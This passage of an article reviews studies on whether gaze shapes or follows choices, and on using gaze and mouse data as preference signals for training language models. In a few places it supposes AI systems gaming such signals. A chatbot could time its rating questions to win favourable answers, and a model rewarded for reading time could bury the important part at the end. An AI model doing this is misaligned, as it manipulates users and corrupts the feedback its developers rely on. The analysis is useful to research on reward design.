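Here d sets the speed of the decision, and θ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the snack the person isn't looking at. The best fit to the snack data was d = 0.0002 and θ = 0.3, so a snack loses 70% of its influence while the person looks at the other one.

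Suppose someone rates the left snack 4 and the right snack 6. While they look left, x rises by 0.0002 × (4 − 0.3 × 6) = 0.00044 per millisecond, ignoring the noise. While they look right, it falls by 0.00096 per millisecond. If they look at each for half a second, x reaches 0.22 − 0.48 = −0.26, which favours the snack they prefer. But if they look left for 700 milliseconds and right for 300, x reaches 0.31 − 0.29 = +0.02, which slightly favours the snack they like less. The noise typically moves x by about 0.6 over a second, so they could still choose either snack.

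The model also covers things people dislike. If both options are rated −5, looking left moves x away from the left option. This fits a finding mentioned in *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* that people choose an unpleasant item less often the longer they look at it.

### Whether gaze shapes a choice or follows it

If looking at an answer makes people more likely to choose it, a system that draws their eyes to one of two answers could change the preference it is supposed to measure. Recordings of people looking freely can't show whether this happens, because people also look at what they already like. To test this, experimenters have to control where people look.

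Several experiments have tested whether directing people's gaze changes their choices. When Shimojo's group made people turn their eyes towards one face more often than the other, preferences shifted towards that face by about 10%, according to *Eye Movements in Risky Choice*. Showing one face for longer without making people move their eyes had no such effect. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, found that directing people's attention also biased their choices about what they saw, as the model predicts. But the effects are usually small. A meta-analysis of consumer choices found that directing attention to an option typically raises the chance of choosing it from 50% to between 52% and 54%.

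Le Pelley and Newell (2026), in *Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects*, tried a subtler method in two experiments with 217 students. The students chose between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number. The researchers used an eye tracker to time when they asked for the choice. In some trials, they asked only after the student had looked at the safe option for at least 750 milliseconds and at the gamble for at least 250, and in others the reverse. In nearly nine out of ten trials, the student was looking at the option with the 750-millisecond minimum when the options disappeared and the question appeared.

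After each choice, the computer made the chosen option a little worse and the other a little better, until the student had no clear preference. Students valued 100 certain points as much as a 50% chance of 283 points when the question came while they were looking at the safe option, and as much as a 50% chance of 266 when it came while they were looking at the gamble. They still took the numbers into account, and when one option was obviously better, they picked it at least 95% of the time.

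Total looking time can't explain this result, since the students had looked at the favoured option for no longer than the other. Le Pelley and Newell conclude that the last look causally influences the choice. But the experiment controlled when the question came and let the students look where they liked. Their eyes may have followed a passing inclination, in which case the question may have come while they were leaning towards the favoured option. Either way, a chatbot that asked "Is this answer better?" at a well-chosen moment could get more favourable ratings without changing the answer.

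The strongest evidence against a large causal effect comes from *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026). The paper uses data from earlier snack experiments to test two predictions of the drift-diffusion model, which Krajbich helped create.

The first is that the last look should matter more when both snacks are good. Looking at one snack moves x towards it by 0.28 per second when both are rated 2, and by 1.12, four times as much, when both are rated 8. But in all four datasets that recorded the last look, its link with the choice was no stronger for highly rated snacks.

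The model's second prediction is that people who choose the snack they had rated lower will have looked at it for an unusually long time, because the extra looking has to make up for the lower rating. In the data, they looked at their chosen snack for no longer than people who chose the snack they had rated higher.

Zylberberg and colleagues therefore built a model in which gaze has no influence on the decision. In the model, a person decides, looks at the chosen snack about a third of a second later, and usually presses the key after that. The delays vary, so averaging many of these sudden jumps produces a smooth drift like the gaze cascade. The researchers fitted the model only to people's choices and response times, yet it reproduced the drift. It also correctly predicted that people would look at the chosen snack even more just after pressing the key.

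They suggest that people look at what they have chosen because, outside the laboratory, they would usually reach for it next. If so, the last second of gaze in the picture study, like the look at the kettle before the hand moves, shows a proximal intention the person has already formed.

This model doesn't explain everything either. It doesn't predict that, in trials with only two or three looks, people who looked longer at the first snack were more likely to choose it. Combining the two models didn't fix all the errors. The researchers conclude that gaze before a choice probably reflects both the decision and what follows it.

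A causal effect of 2 to 4 percentage points would still matter in a large collection of judgements if it were always in the same direction. Papadopoulos and colleagues placed the pictures left and right at random, which stops a habit of looking left from favouring one AI system. Random placement doesn't help when something in the output itself draws the eye, because a system that makes brighter pictures or puts more words in bold attracts extra looks on whichever side its output appears.

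### Readers who took longer over the rejected answer

With text, a longer look at an answer may be a sign that the reader prefers the other one. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the gaze of 24 people as they read pairs of answers from OASST1, one of the collections used to test GazeReward. Each person judged 30 pairs, reading the two answers one after the other and then saying which they preferred. They could skip questions they didn't know enough about.

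People spent more time per word on the rejected answers, made more fixations per word, and had longer first fixations. The differences were reliable but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the differences between answers follow a bell curve, the rejected answer took more time per word in about 58 out of 100 pairs.

But the "rejected" labels came from volunteers when OASST1 was created, not from the 24 readers in the study. The readers' own choices matched those labels only 58% of the time, and chance would give 50%. The result is therefore about how people read answers that other people had ranked lower. The researchers also recorded the readers' choices, so they could easily repeat the analysis with those.

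Part of the difference may come from the texts themselves. A gaze predictor given only the words also predicted longer reading times and longer first fixations for the rejected answers. The preferred answers were also longer, and people may skim long answers more, which would lower their reading time per word even if they liked both answers equally.

### Gaze compared with mouse movements

Most people who use language models won't have a laboratory eye tracker, but many have a webcam. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users rate answers, and hope to learn from the others' gaze and mouse activity.

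The IFLLM dataset contains webcam gaze recordings of 59 online workers who questioned language models about topics of their choice. In half of the tasks, the workers saw answers from two models side by side and marked which they preferred. Ten times a second, the website recorded which character in an answer they were looking at and where the mouse was. The website used large type to make up for the lower accuracy of webcams.

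The researchers then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, to predict the preferred answer. Its features included how long each person spent on an answer and how far they got through it. People who read further tended to prefer that answer. In a second step, the researchers used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimisation. GPT-4.1 mini scored the new answers from 1 to 10 against answers from the same models before this step:

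| Signals used | Accuracy in predicting the preference (%) | Improvement in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5 ± 3.5 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9 ± 1.3 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7 ± 1.0 | 0.35 ± 0.05 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 0.19 ± 0.05 |
| The workers' own ratings | (not applicable) | 0.11 ± 0.05 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised accuracy by only 1.5 points, about as much as the results vary by chance. It also made the training less effective. Chang and colleagues suspect that the program had learned from noise in the webcam data. Mouse data was most useful with long answers, which people have to scroll, while gaze mattered more with short ones.

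The random forest learned from the ratings people gave when asked, so the bottom row doesn't show that behaviour is a better guide than those ratings. Training with the random forest also gave more weight to pairs where its prediction was confident, which wasn't possible with plain ratings.

The accuracy figures are probably also too high. The researchers chose the 50 most useful features by looking at all the data, including the parts they later used for testing. With all the features, accuracy was only 60.7%. They also don't describe testing on workers whose data was left out of training, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. Some mouse features covered the time when people were marking their preference, so the mouse's path towards a button might have revealed the answer.

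The weakest result came from the task closest to everyday use, in which workers scored a single answer from 1 to 5. Someone talking to a chatbot also usually sees one answer and has nothing to choose between, so there is no reason to expect a gaze cascade. The features explained only about 5% of the variation in scores, partly because some workers were more generous than others and few varied their scores much. But a company that wanted to learn from the majority of its users, who don't rate answers, would face the same differences between people and have no ratings to correct for them.

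A reward model that requires gaze or mouse data as input can't score an answer that nobody has read, so developers would have to show people new answers in every round of training.

### A listener's eyes as feedback

Gaze may be more useful for checking whether someone has understood. If one person says "the bowl on the bottom left" and the other looks at the correct bowl, the description has worked and the speaker can stop. Wright and Suhr (2026) used this idea in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* to train a vision-language model to describe objects in photographs.

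The researchers first trained a listener model on about 17,000 recordings of people looking at photographs while they heard a description. This model predicts where a person would look after each word. The researchers then trained a speaker model to describe objects to the listener model, rewarding it for guiding the predicted gaze. They did not track anyone's eyes while the speaker model was learning.

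One version rewards each word for how much closer it brings the gaze to the object:

reward = (distance before the word − distance after it) / distance at the start

Suppose the listener's gaze starts 200 pixels from a man in a pink shirt. If it is 80 pixels away after "pink", that word gets a reward of (200 − 80) / 200 = 0.6. If the gaze reaches the man after "shirt", that word gets 0.4. Further words about his hair get no reward, so the model learns to leave them out. In another version, every word gets the same reward if the gaze reaches the object at any point in the description.

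The researchers also trained speakers with a listener that hadn't learned from human gaze and simply pointed at the object it thought the description meant. They then tested the descriptions on real people, who heard them and clicked on the object:

| Training | Correct clicks (%) | Words | Seconds to find the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 75.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 |
| Reward for each word, gaze listener | 75.5 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
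| Reward for each word, pointing listener | 73.9 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Reward if any word succeeds, gaze listener | 80.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Reward if any word succeeds, pointing listener | 85.0 | 24.4 | 11.3 |
| Reward only for the final result, pointing listener | 86.0 | 18.1 | 8.8 |
| Descriptions written by people | 92.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |

The improvement to 80.0% correct and the reduction to 4.0 words reported in the paper's summary come from two different models. The short descriptions were hardly more successful than the originals, though people found the object three seconds sooner with them.

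The descriptions in the second row seem to be short mostly because each word was rewarded separately, since the pointing listener produced almost the same result with the same reward. Human gaze made a clearer difference when any successful word was enough to earn the reward. It kept descriptions to less than half the length but lowered accuracy by five points. The speaker trained with gaze and a reward for each word relied mostly on position, as people do, using phrases like "bottom-left".

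This is an easier use of gaze than inferring a preference, since the goal is already known. The system only has to check whether the listener's eyes have reached a known place. Gaze measured from the actual listener could also show, for example, that this person has misunderstood a word most people would understand. Wright and Suhr's system can't do that because it predicts the gaze of a typical listener.

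### The choice and the reasons for it

Suppose two people both prefer picture A to picture B, one because a hand in B has a sixth finger and the other because A has warm light. They make the same choice, and they may both end up looking at A in the same way during the last second before choosing. A program can predict both choices correctly without detecting that the first person would have chosen B if the hand had been right.

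A reward model needs that kind of information to score new pictures. If it learns only that people like warm light, it will give high scores to warmly lit pictures even when the hands in them have six fingers. The cup on the red mat posed the same problem.

Gaze might help to identify the reason for a choice, but none of these studies has shown that it does. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted looks at each whole picture and acknowledge that they didn't examine which parts people looked at. More detailed data would at least narrow down the possible reasons. A person who never looked at the hand probably didn't choose because of it. A long look at the hand could mean admiration or disapproval, but disapproval is a little more likely if the person rejected that picture.

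The same ambiguity affects text. Someone who reads an answer to the end may find it interesting or may still be looking for the part that answers their question. Chang and colleagues' random forest treats reading further as a good sign. If developers rewarded a language model for keeping people reading over many rounds of training, it could learn to put the important part last. Their single round of training showed no sign of padding, and the answers became slightly shorter, but one round gives a model little opportunity to exploit the signal.

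Researchers could test whether gaze reveals reasons by making pairs of pictures that differ in two known ways, such as the number of fingers on a hand and the colour of the light. After each choice, they would correct the number of fingers and ask the person to choose again. Anyone who switched to the other picture had cared about the hand. A program would then try to predict who switched, using only gaze recorded during the first choice, up to two seconds before the key press. If it predicted no better from a person's own gaze than from the gaze of someone else who made the same first choice, the recording would have added no information about that person's reasons.
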